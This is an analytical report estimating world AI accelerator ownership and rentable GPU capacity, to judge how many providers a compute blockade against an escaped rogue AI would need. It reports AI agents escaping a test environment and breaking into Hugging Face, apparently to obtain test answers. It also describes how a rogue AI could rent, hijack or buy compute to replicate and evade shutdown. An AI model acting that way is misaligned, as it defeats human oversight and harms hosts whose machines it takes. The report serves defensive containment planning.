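# How concentrated rentable GPU capacity is, and how many providers a compute blockade would need

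## What is a compute blockade, and what would it have to deny?

A compute blockade is a hypothetical joint refusal by the companies that rent out AI chips to supply computing power ("compute") to a rogue AI. A rogue AI here means one or more AI agents (programs built on an AI model that carry out long tasks on their own) that run, cover their own costs and copy themselves outside any person's control. Without its own chips, a rogue AI would have to run on other people's machines, and the owners could in principle refuse to serve it. How much that would limit it depends on how many owners there are, how much compute each one has and how many would have to agree.

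No one has attempted a compute blockade. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes AI systems that break into other people's computers, or break out of their own confinement, from systems that escape altogether. Break-ins and breakouts have happened, but full escape, which a blockade would be meant to counter, remains hypothetical.

The question became practical in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to a test. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the break-in began on 9 July and that Hugging Face contained it on 13 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of Safe Superintelligence, later warned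 on X that when agents next go rogue, "they'll try taking over a neocloud to run more copies" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*). Neoclouds are newer cloud firms whose main business is renting out AI chips.

Some specialists think the word "rogue" gives the July agents too much credit. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne blamed the episode on negligence, according to ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that basic, well-known precautions would have stopped it, though he expects containment to get harder as models improve. Both are talking about how to prevent an escape, whereas a blockade is a response to one that has already happened.

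### Why an AI system needs accelerators

A trained model is a file containing a long list of numbers, called weights. To produce each fragment of text, a computer combines the input with billions of these weights. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation. It performs many of the multiplications this requires at once and keeps the weights in fast memory close by. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, originally developed for drawing images). Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are also accelerators. Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, measured in peak 8-bit operations per second.

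Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators working together, but running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a freely downloadable model with 122 billion weights, which runs on two H100s at a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour. It needs two mainly because its weights take up about 122 gigabytes at one byte each, and a standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

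*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference behind the case for acting on chips rather than the model. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person's use of them takes nothing from anyone else. Once a model's weights have leaked, nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy. But the weights do nothing until a machine runs them. Accelerators are physical objects, so whoever controls them can keep others from using them, a property the paper calls excludability.

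An AI without hardware could buy, hijack or rent accelerators. Buying is slow and conspicuous, since chips need a delivery address, a building, a power supply and installation, and the AI would have to find people or companies to arrange these. Hijacking means breaking into machines and running copies there until the owner notices. Renting requires an account and a means of payment. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technology risks, told ETV Bharat that an AI could approach a cloud provider and end up on hardware that its developer does not control.

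A blockade prevents renting but does much less to prevent theft, and a provider that joins it and then loses control of its servers contributes nothing. Sutskever warned about theft, so he called for better cybersecurity at the neoclouds. His warning is worth taking seriously because Nanos and colleagues, writing for the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, found simple, publicly known weaknesses when they tested 25 providers over about four months in 2026. Some of these weaknesses let one customer reach another customer's data or machines.

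### Refusing accounts and ending them

In a compute blockade, providers would refuse to open new accounts for the rogue AI or anyone acting on its behalf, and would close the accounts it was already using to run. In an emergency, closing existing accounts matters more at first, because refusing new ones would not stop the copies already running.

Rented compute lends itself to a blockade. GPU rental usually falls under the legal category of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the renting of raw computing, storage and networking. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that an IaaS provider sells computing power only at the time of use and can restrict it or shut it off at any point. A manufacturer usually can't do this once it has shipped a chip. The provider also meters each customer's use, at least for billing.

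A blockade requires someone to identify its target, however, and metering does not reveal what a customer is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest study of cloud providers as enforcers of AI rules, concludes that billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider measure how much compute a job uses and recognise its general type, such as the training of a very large model. For finer detail, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data. A provider could therefore probably tell that an account was running some language model around the clock, but thousands of ordinary businesses do the same. In most cases, the provider would have to learn that the account belonged to an escaped AI from the developer that lost the model, from investigators or from a victim.

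In the July break-in, the agents launched their attack from machines at the cloud company Modal, though they had no account there. ITWeb's *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve* reports a statement from Modal that one of its customers had put an application on the open internet that ran any code a visitor submitted, without checking who the visitor was. The agents' code ran inside that customer's container, and Modal said that its platform was never compromised. A blacklist of names or an identity check at sign-up would have missed the agents, because the account belonged to a bystander. Closing the account would have stopped them, but it would also have cut off the bystander. Attribution was also a central difficulty in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. They needed to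 know who or what was behind the attack before they could settle on an international response.

### Who has proposed one

The study by Heim and colleagues comes closest to a published proposal for a compute blockade. They want providers to restrict access for customers who break the rules and to disable AI systems whose activity is uncontrollable, such as one that spreads like a computer worm by copying itself from machine to machine. They also argue that many countries need to adopt the scheme, since AI activity would otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. An earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), recommended that the US government require providers to identify their customers, as Microsoft had already proposed.

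These proposals only partly fit a rogue AI. Heim and colleagues were concerned with customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. That advice is sensible for regulating AI developers, because there are few of them and they need enormous clusters. But an escaped model that rented two chips in one place and four in another would fall below any such threshold. A blockade would therefore have to cover small customers and the small providers that both proposals would exempt.

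Other work mostly mentions the idea in passing. AI companies are experimenting with layers of defence that would detect suspicious agents, stop them and shut down the resources they run on, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI's version is an emergency brake for its own systems, which would be of little use once a model was running on someone else's hardware. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last resorts against an AI already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet and the release of specialised AI tools to fight it. Denying the AI compute was not among them, although it would do far less damage than the first two.

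Some people expect any such effort to fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, secure compute and evade shutdown, and concludes that no party would have the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere once the agents were loose. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) calls all attempts at control futile, partly because most apply in only one country and most do not affect models that people run on their own machines. The second objection identifies a real limit, because no blockade would stop a model small enough to run on a desktop computer. The strength of the first depends on how much capacity lies in how many countries, which can be estimated.

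### Who rents out accelerators

The largest owners of data centres are called hyperscalers. Here the word means Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle; Heim and colleagues also include Apple and the Chinese firms Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Of these five, all but Meta run large public clouds. Meta has historically had no cloud division and has kept its accelerators for its own use.

Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are younger companies, and many offer little besides the chips. Nanos and colleagues credit a colleague at SemiAnalysis with coining the word around October 2024. Mark Boost, who runs the cloud provider Civo, told Computer Weekly's *Weighing up the enterprise risks of neocloud providers* that customers who want only a few GPUs can get access but are then left to manage on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all rent from neoclouds.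 The same chip can therefore appear in the figures of both the neocloud that owns it and the larger company that uses it or rents it on, so any count of capacity has to avoid counting it twice.

The long tail of providers below the major neoclouds consists of regional clouds, small hosts with perhaps a few servers each, and marketplaces. A marketplace lists accelerators belonging to many separate hosts and takes the payment, but may own no chips itself. If a marketplace joined a blockade, it would close one sales channel, but its hosts could still list the same machines elsewhere.

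### From all accelerators to what a blockade would leave

Four quantities, each narrower than the last, are easy to confuse. The first is the world's stock of accelerators. The second is the stock that a given firm owns, which measures the firm's size but not how much of its hardware outsiders could ever use. The third, rentable capacity, is the part of the stock that owners offer to outside customers on any terms, including multi-year contracts for whole buildings. The fourth, obtainable capacity, is the part of rentable capacity that a new customer could get now because nobody else has a contract for it.

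Nearly all the capacity of a company like CoreWeave is rentable, but very little of it may be free. Asianet Newsable reports that CoreWeave took in $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and had a backlog of $104.2 billion in contracted future revenue. That is about ten years' revenue at the same pace, though some of it is presumably for data centres that CoreWeave has yet to build. In Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, Greg Clark of the IT firm GDT warned customers not to assume they could replace a failed provider, because spare capacity had become very hard to find.

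Two more terms describe the blockade itself. Coverage is the share of rentable capacity held by providers that take part. It goes by capacity and not by the number of firms, so that one hyperscaler can outweigh hundreds of small hosts. Residual capacity is what the remaining providers hold:

residual capacity = rentable capacity × (1 − coverage)

The number of model copies that could run outside a blockade depends on the world's total rentable capacity as well as the share that participating providers hold. Suppose that total is 10 million H100e (a round number, not an estimate) and participating providers hold 95% of it. The other 5% is 500,000 H100e, enough to run 250,000 copies of the Qwen model at once, at two H100s per copy. If the total were 100,000 H100e, the same 5% would be 5,000 H100e, enough for 2,500 copies.

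The same formula gives the coverage needed to limit the residual to a chosen amount: 1 − (that amount ÷ rentable capacity). Leaving no more than 1,000 H100e out of 10 million would take 99.99% coverage. The required coverage rises as the industry grows. If rentable capacity doubles, the share held by non-participants has to halve to keep the residual the same.

Residual capacity is the most a rogue AI could rent, and on any given day it could rent less, because existing contracts would tie up some of that capacity. If only one in fifty of the 500,000 leftover H100e were available, the AI could rent 10,000, enough for 5,000 copies. This added protection comes from a tight market, not from the blockade. It weakens whenever contracts lapse, demand falls or a customer sublets spare machines, and it gives no protection against an AI that breaks into machines instead of renting them.

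## Who owns the world's AI accelerators?

At the end of 2025, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google alone owned about a quarter. Both estimates come from *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), in which the research institute Epoch AI divides the accelerators sold since 2022 among the companies that own them. The published shares stop at the end of 2025 because the data for the first quarter of 2026 were not yet final.

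Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. About 16 million of these were running, if chips start running three months after sale. The count covers data-centre chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI considers few by comparison.

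Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives an older total of more than 15 million H100e, which still circulates. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates it to 8 January 2026. Shipments in the last quarter of 2025 probably explain the gap between the older and newer totals. The five suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100e that quarter, going by the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*.

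### The largest owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the figures and 90% intervals for Google and Meta in the table below, and the figure for xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX now owns. Amazon's and Oracle's are rounded figures from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The Chinese figure is an Epoch estimate that the New York Times published in July 2026, in an article excerpted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Microsoft's figure is the hyperscalers' 71% minus the other four hyperscalers' holdings, and "Other" is the 20 million total minus the holdings of every named owner.

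| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Share of world total | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 25% | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Microsoft | about 3.4 million | 17% | – |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12–13% | – |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 12% | 1.87–2.84 million |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | – |
| *Five hyperscalers together* | *about 14.2 million* | *71%* | – |
| Chinese customers, official channels | 1.16 million | 6% | – |
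| CoreWeave | 781,000 | 4% | 758,000–805,000 |
| xAI (Colossus 1 and 2) | 554,000 | 3% | 554,000–714,000 |
| Other | about 3.3 million | 17% | – |

A dash marks a figure that was rounded or calculated by subtraction and has no interval. Microsoft's figure is the least certain because it is a remainder, so it includes the rounding errors in the other figures. If the world total were a million higher, Microsoft's figure would rise by about 700,000.

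The rows also differ slightly in what they include. The hyperscalers' rows include chips that vendors have delivered but that are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that only 3.42 million of Google's 4.98 million H100e were running, and 1.72 million of Meta's 2.31 million. The rows for CoreWeave and xAI cover mainly hardware in operation, so they slightly understate those companies' holdings relative to the others.

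About three-quarters of Google's capacity consists of TPUs. Through 2025 Google owned all TPUs, so it could have refused anyone access to a whole family of chips. Anthropic has now ordered $21 billion worth of its own from Broadcom, which supplies TPUs. Epoch AI interprets Broadcom's statements to mean about one gigawatt of TPUs in 2026. That is roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, which is more capacity than Chinese companies held through official channels at the end of 2025.

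Other owners have grown too. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in Colossus by the middle of 2026, two and a half times the figure in the table. Epoch expects the number of AI chips to double roughly every nine months, according to the New York Times article. At that pace, 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 40 million by the end of September 2026. The shares are therefore safer to use than the absolute numbers, though they may have changed too.

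### Why earlier reports put the hyperscalers lower

Reports from April 2026 give the five hyperscalers a smaller share. Network World reported "more than 60%" in its coverage of the dataset's launch, and Epoch AI first put the share at about two-thirds.

The difference comes from double counting. Epoch AI (2026) records in the dataset's changelog that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", so it counted them twice. This inflated the world total by around a million H100e, or about 5%. Epoch corrected the error on 15 April. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026), published the next day, still gives what looks like the uncorrected total, 21.3 million.

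If the five companies owned 14.2 million H100e, they held 67% of the 21.3 million total. Removing the million that Epoch had counted twice lowers the total to 20.3 million and raises their share to 70%. This fits the launch announcement, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which now gives the share as "over 70%".

### From Nvidia's revenue to each owner's chips

No register of accelerators exists, so Epoch AI infers who owns them, starting from the number of chips sold. Its *AI Chip Sales* estimates that number mostly by dividing revenue by the average chip price, using chip companies' accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports.

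Some of these chips are easy to assign. TPUs go to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips, which make up roughly two-thirds of the world total, are harder to assign because the company has a wide range of customers and rarely names them in its accounts.

Nvidia reports what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and it is usually about half. Epoch AI had to work out which customers each statement covered. For the quarter ending January 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Adding Meta would bring the share to around 60%. A year later, Nvidia attributed slightly over 50% to its top five customers, which Epoch takes to include Meta. On Epoch's reading, the hyperscalers' share had therefore dropped by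 several percentage points. Epoch also assumes that Nvidia counts chips sold through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro as sales to the company that ends up with them.

Epoch used analysts' estimates to divide that half among the hyperscalers. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated chips rather than revenue, putting the 2024 totals at 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. The two sets of estimates are broadly consistent once Epoch converts them to the same scale. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's 19% of total revenue is about 21% of data-centre revenue. On the same basis, Meta's share is 11%, and Amazon's and Google's are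 8% each.

Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2024, so the 2024 splits could have been misleading for 2025. Epoch therefore compared them with the hyperscalers' reported capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment). If Meta had stayed at 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller share of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025, just as Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It kept Microsoft at 21%, raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each, and put Oracle at 7–8%. The check works less well for Google and Amazon because both also spend heavily on their own chips, as Amazon does on warehouses.

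Oracle had the least analyst coverage, so Epoch checked its estimated share against the chips installed at Oracle's largest site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. A 7–8% share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Abilene had about 250,000 H100e installed by September, or about half of that total, which is a believable fraction for a company's biggest project.

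A share of revenue is not yet a share of chips, because large customers pay less per chip. Call the full price P, the hyperscalers' discount d and their share of the market h. Hyperscalers pay P(1 − d) and everyone else pays P, so the average price is:

P × [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)] = P × (1 − h×d)

Dividing this average by the price that hyperscalers pay shows how many more chips they get for their money than the average price would suggest:

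(1 − h×d) / (1 − d)

Epoch sets h at about 0.5 and takes d from SemiAnalysis, which reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less than neoclouds for servers. A 5% discount gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. A 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Microsoft, with 21% of revenue, therefore gets about 22% of the chips. Customers who pay full price get 2.5–5% fewer chips than their revenue share suggests, which slightly reduces the share of chips outside the hyperscalers.

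We can use the same numbers to roughly check the Microsoft row in the table. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, including about 400,000 to Chinese customers through official channels. About 22% of the remainder is 2.8 million. Omdia's figures for AMD imply that Microsoft bought about three AMD chips for every five that Meta bought, which adds perhaps 300,000 H100e. This gives a total of a little over 3 million, compared with 3.4 million by subtraction. The two estimates are close enough to support the ranking, but the second digit is unreliable.

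### Counting CoreWeave's chips by their electricity

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, publishes enough data for a more direct count. In March 2025, as it prepared to go public, it reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts during 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Nearly all of the added GPUs were H100s or the closely related H200s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI attributes the rest to the surrounding server and networking equipment.

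For 2025, CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, which rose by 490 megawatts to 850 megawatts. Epoch estimates from this that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs, assuming that it bought the same mix as Nvidia's other customers outside China and that the chips took between five weeks and three months to go live. Epoch allows 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300. If CoreWeave had installed only B300s, it would have added 217,000 GPUs. Dividing by 1,472 watts per GPU would give 333,000, which is too many because Nvidia's newer chips need more power.

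That brings the deployed fleet to about 497,000 GPUs at the end of 2025. Each of the newer chips is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so the fleet amounts to 781,000 H100e. Including chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed raises the total to about 852,000.

Two checks support the estimate. At typical rental prices and with 80% of the chips in use, such a fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The Abilene campus holds about 864 H100e per megawatt, and at that ratio CoreWeave would have 734,000 H100e. That is outside Epoch's 90% interval, so the interval is probably too narrow. It includes uncertainty about the chip mix, the delay and the power needs of the newer chips, but it is based on the assumption that CoreWeave's megawatts cover only computing equipment, not cooling and the rest of the building.

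### Who owns the rest

About a sixth of the world's capacity falls under "Other", and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Neoclouds may own most of it. Epoch names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda and counts at least dozens more. The rest belongs to research institutions, such as the US national laboratories, and to companies that run AI on their own machines. One of these companies, Tesla, reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025. State-backed projects outside the United States accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, but companies own most of these projects, so they largely overlap with the neoclouds.

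CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. CoreWeave has an interest in promoting this claim, which may not refer to chips. If it does, those 15 companies together owned less than 800,000 H100e, and about 2.5 million belonged to smaller clouds, clouds elsewhere and organisations that bought chips for their own use. A blockade could therefore include every well-known neocloud and still miss most of the compute in "Other".

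Some of the missing chips may be in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls, and counts them separately from the official figure. Most appear to have passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, so they would fall under "Other" in the table. At the upper end of the range, they would make up almost half of that category.

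### Owning, using and renting out

Epoch AI assigns each chip to one owner, regardless of who uses it. This avoids double counting but leaves two of the largest users out of the table. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic about 1.19 million, and they owned almost none of it. Epoch counts that capacity under Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave.

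Owners also don't always decide who can use their chips. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out again to its own customers. Microsoft then opens and closes those customers' accounts. Control can change hands without a sale. SpaceX kept Colossus 1 for its own AI work until May 2026, when it agreed to rent the entire site to Anthropic.

Ownership is an even poorer guide to what a newcomer could rent. At the end of 2025, Meta owned almost three times as much accelerator capacity as CoreWeave but had no cloud business. A single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue that year.

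## How much of that capacity can an outsider rent, and from whom?

At the end of 2025, outsiders could in principle rent about half of the world's running accelerators, but a new customer could probably have rented only about 1% of them within a month. The 1% is partly a guess, because providers do not publish how much of their capacity is free.

Both figures are shares of the 16 million H100e running at the time, since nobody can rent a chip that hasn't been installed. Where Epoch AI has not estimated how much of an owner's hardware was running, the calculations below assume the worldwide ratio of four-fifths.

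### What owners keep for themselves

Google probably rents out about a third of its chips. Its finance chief said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But much of what Google Cloud sells is access to Gemini, Google's own family of models. A business that buys this sends in a request and gets an answer back. It can't load a different model onto the chips, so the service is no use to an escaped AI that needs somewhere to run its own weights. Epoch's central guess is that Google's models take up 35% of the cloud half, with a 90% interval of 20–61%. That leaves about a third of Google's 3.42 million running H100e for outside renters:

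3.42 million × 50% × 65% = about 1.1 million H100e

Microsoft and Amazon do not publish a comparable split. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft may have used up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. That would be up to 435,000 H100e, or about 16% of Microsoft's running chips, not counting what it used for its own products. The share the two companies rent out could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

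Meta still appears to rent out no compute. *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was building a cloud business, and later in July *Meta is reportedly considering a multibillion-dollar data center deal with Anthropic* (Bell, 2026) identified Anthropic as a possible first customer. When Meta launched a business for corporate customers, it offered models, agents and coding tools but announced no specific plans to lease out data centres, according to Engadget's *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending*. In early December, *Meta negocia alquilar chips de IA de Google* (Infobae, 2026) described Meta as still exploring whether to rent out compute. At the time, Meta was negotiating to rent 375 megawatts of Google's TPUs, which suggests that it has little compute to spare.

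SpaceX now rents out a large amount of GPU capacity. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e, and the AI start-up Reflection has a smaller deal. Colossus 1 and the GPUs for Google total about 560,000 H100e, or 40% of SpaceX's mid-year capacity.

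These deals made SpaceX one of the world's ten largest cloud companies within months. It took about 3% of the $167.7 billion that customers spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm Synergy in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). That is about $5 billion, and Anthropic's payments alone would make up three-quarters of it. Outsiders can therefore rent SpaceX's capacity, but so far it has gone to a few very large tenants.

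### How the rentable chips divide

The tables below estimate how rentable capacity was divided at the end of 2025, before SpaceX had any tenants. The three cases differ in how much capacity they assign to the long tail, because its many small providers would be the hardest to bring into a blockade. In the low case, the hyperscalers rent out most of their chips and the long tail is small. The high case assumes the opposite.

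Chinese clouds have their own row because companies such as Alibaba and Tencent are too large for the long tail but are not among the five hyperscalers.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Google's cloud half that outsiders can rent | 80% | 65% | 39% |
| Share of Microsoft's and Amazon's running chips that they rent out | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Share of Oracle's running chips that it rents out | 100% | 100% | 100% |
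| Share of running chips under "Other" that owners rent out | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Part of "Other" that belongs to the next 15 neoclouds after CoreWeave | 700,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of running chips in China that owners rent out | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Only the Google row comes from published estimates. The row for the next 15 neoclouds relies on CoreWeave's claim to be larger than all of them combined. The other percentages are judgements. The owners under "Other" had about 2.6 million H100e running.

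In the central case, among the hyperscalers, Google rents out 1.1 million H100e, Microsoft and Amazon together rent out 3.3 million, and Oracle rents out 0.8 million. The owners under "Other" rent out 1.6 million, of which 0.6 million belongs to the next 15 neoclouds and 1 million to the long tail.

| Tier | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 6.4 million (76%) | 5.2 million (65%) | 3.8 million (52%) |
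| Major neoclouds | 1.5 million (17%) | 1.4 million (17%) | 1.3 million (17%) |
| Long tail | 0.4 million (4%) | 1.0 million (12%) | 1.6 million (22%) |
| Chinese clouds | 0.2 million (3%) | 0.5 million (6%) | 0.7 million (9%) |
| *Total rentable H100e* | *8.5 million* | *8.0 million* | *7.4 million* |

The central column does not add up exactly because of rounding. The major neoclouds' share varies little because CoreWeave makes up more than half of the tier and its fleet is comparatively well documented. The long tail's share varies fivefold, depending mostly on how many of the owners under "Other" rent out their chips rather than use them themselves.

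### Why cloud revenue makes neoclouds look smaller

Revenue offers a rough check on this split. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon had 28% of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 20% and Google 15%, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports third-quarter shares of 26%, 19% and 16%. With Oracle's 4%, the four hyperscalers that run public clouds took 65% of third-quarter revenue. The central estimate also gives them 65% of rentable accelerators, though the match is partly a coincidence because the two percentages measure different things.

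Neoclouds' shares of revenue and capacity look much further apart. They earned only 5% of cloud revenue in the first quarter, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Annual Revenue Run Rate Topped Half a Trillion Dollars* (2026), but the major ones alone have 17% of rentable capacity in the estimate.

Most of the gap comes from what the market includes. Synergy counts all rented infrastructure, along with the software platforms that run on it and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. Much of that revenue comes from storage, databases and ordinary processors. Neoclouds earn most of their money from accelerators, so their share of the whole market is a poor measure of their share of GPU rental.

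AI-specific services made up about a third of the market in the third quarter, TelecomTV reports. If all the neoclouds' revenue came from such services, their 5% of the whole market would be about 15% of the AI part:

5% ÷ 33% = 15%

This calculation combines figures from different quarters, which probably makes the result too low. Synergy Research Group found that revenue from generative AI services was growing by 165% a year in the second quarter, compared with 43% for the whole market. AI services were therefore a smaller part of the market in the first quarter, when neoclouds had their 5% share. Correcting for this growth gives neoclouds nearly a fifth of AI revenue in that quarter.

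Their share of GPU rental alone was probably even higher, because AI-specific services also include access to finished models. Anthropic, for example, earned 2% of all cloud revenue in the third quarter, as much as CoreWeave, though it owns almost no chips. GPU rental revenue was already growing by more than 200% a year in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*, so shares of the whole cloud market quickly become an outdated guide to GPU rental.

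### What the AI labs already hold

Nearly two-fifths of the 8 million rentable H100e were already in the hands of a few AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
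| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI ran mostly on their parent companies' chips, which the calculation has already removed. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly everything they used, 2.93 million H100e between them. Meta and SpaceXAI rented perhaps another 150,000, bringing the rented total to about 3.1 million.

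The OpenAI figure is fairly solid. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the mix that Nvidia had been selling. Epoch AI's separate estimate, based on going rental prices and the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year, was 1.64 million H100e, or 6% lower.

The Anthropic figure is less reliable because it starts from a competitor's estimate. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. If its compute had been in the same proportion to OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100e, which is below the low end of Epoch's interval.

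Amazon's data centres suggest that this figure is too low. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e of Trainium chips at the end of 2025, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably uses had another 200,000. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs. If the lower figure were right, other customers would have had about 460,000 H100e more than in the central estimate.

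The labs' holdings have probably grown since. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

### Who can get which contract

Not all of the remaining rentable capacity is available to new customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the rental market by contract length.

AI labs dominate the longest deals, which usually last four or five years. These deals are called offtakes because the customer commits to taking a provider's output before the provider has built the capacity. An offtake typically covers a cluster of 50 or 100 megawatts, or more. Fifty megawatts is enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly 60,000 H100e. The labs often help design the cluster, and the neocloud borrows against the signed contract to build it. An unknown customer would have no realistic chance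 of getting such a deal.

Smaller AI labs and companies that build products on AI rent GPUs under privately negotiated contracts lasting from three months to about three years. Most large neoclouds want a commitment of at least a year, and when chips are scarce they can choose their customers and ask for more money upfront. At the price SemiAnalysis recorded in March 2026, $2.35 per GPU per hour, renting 64 H100s for a year would cost about $1.3 million. A rogue AI with that much money and a convincing front company or a human accomplice might manage to sign such a contract, but it would have to negotiate the terms first.

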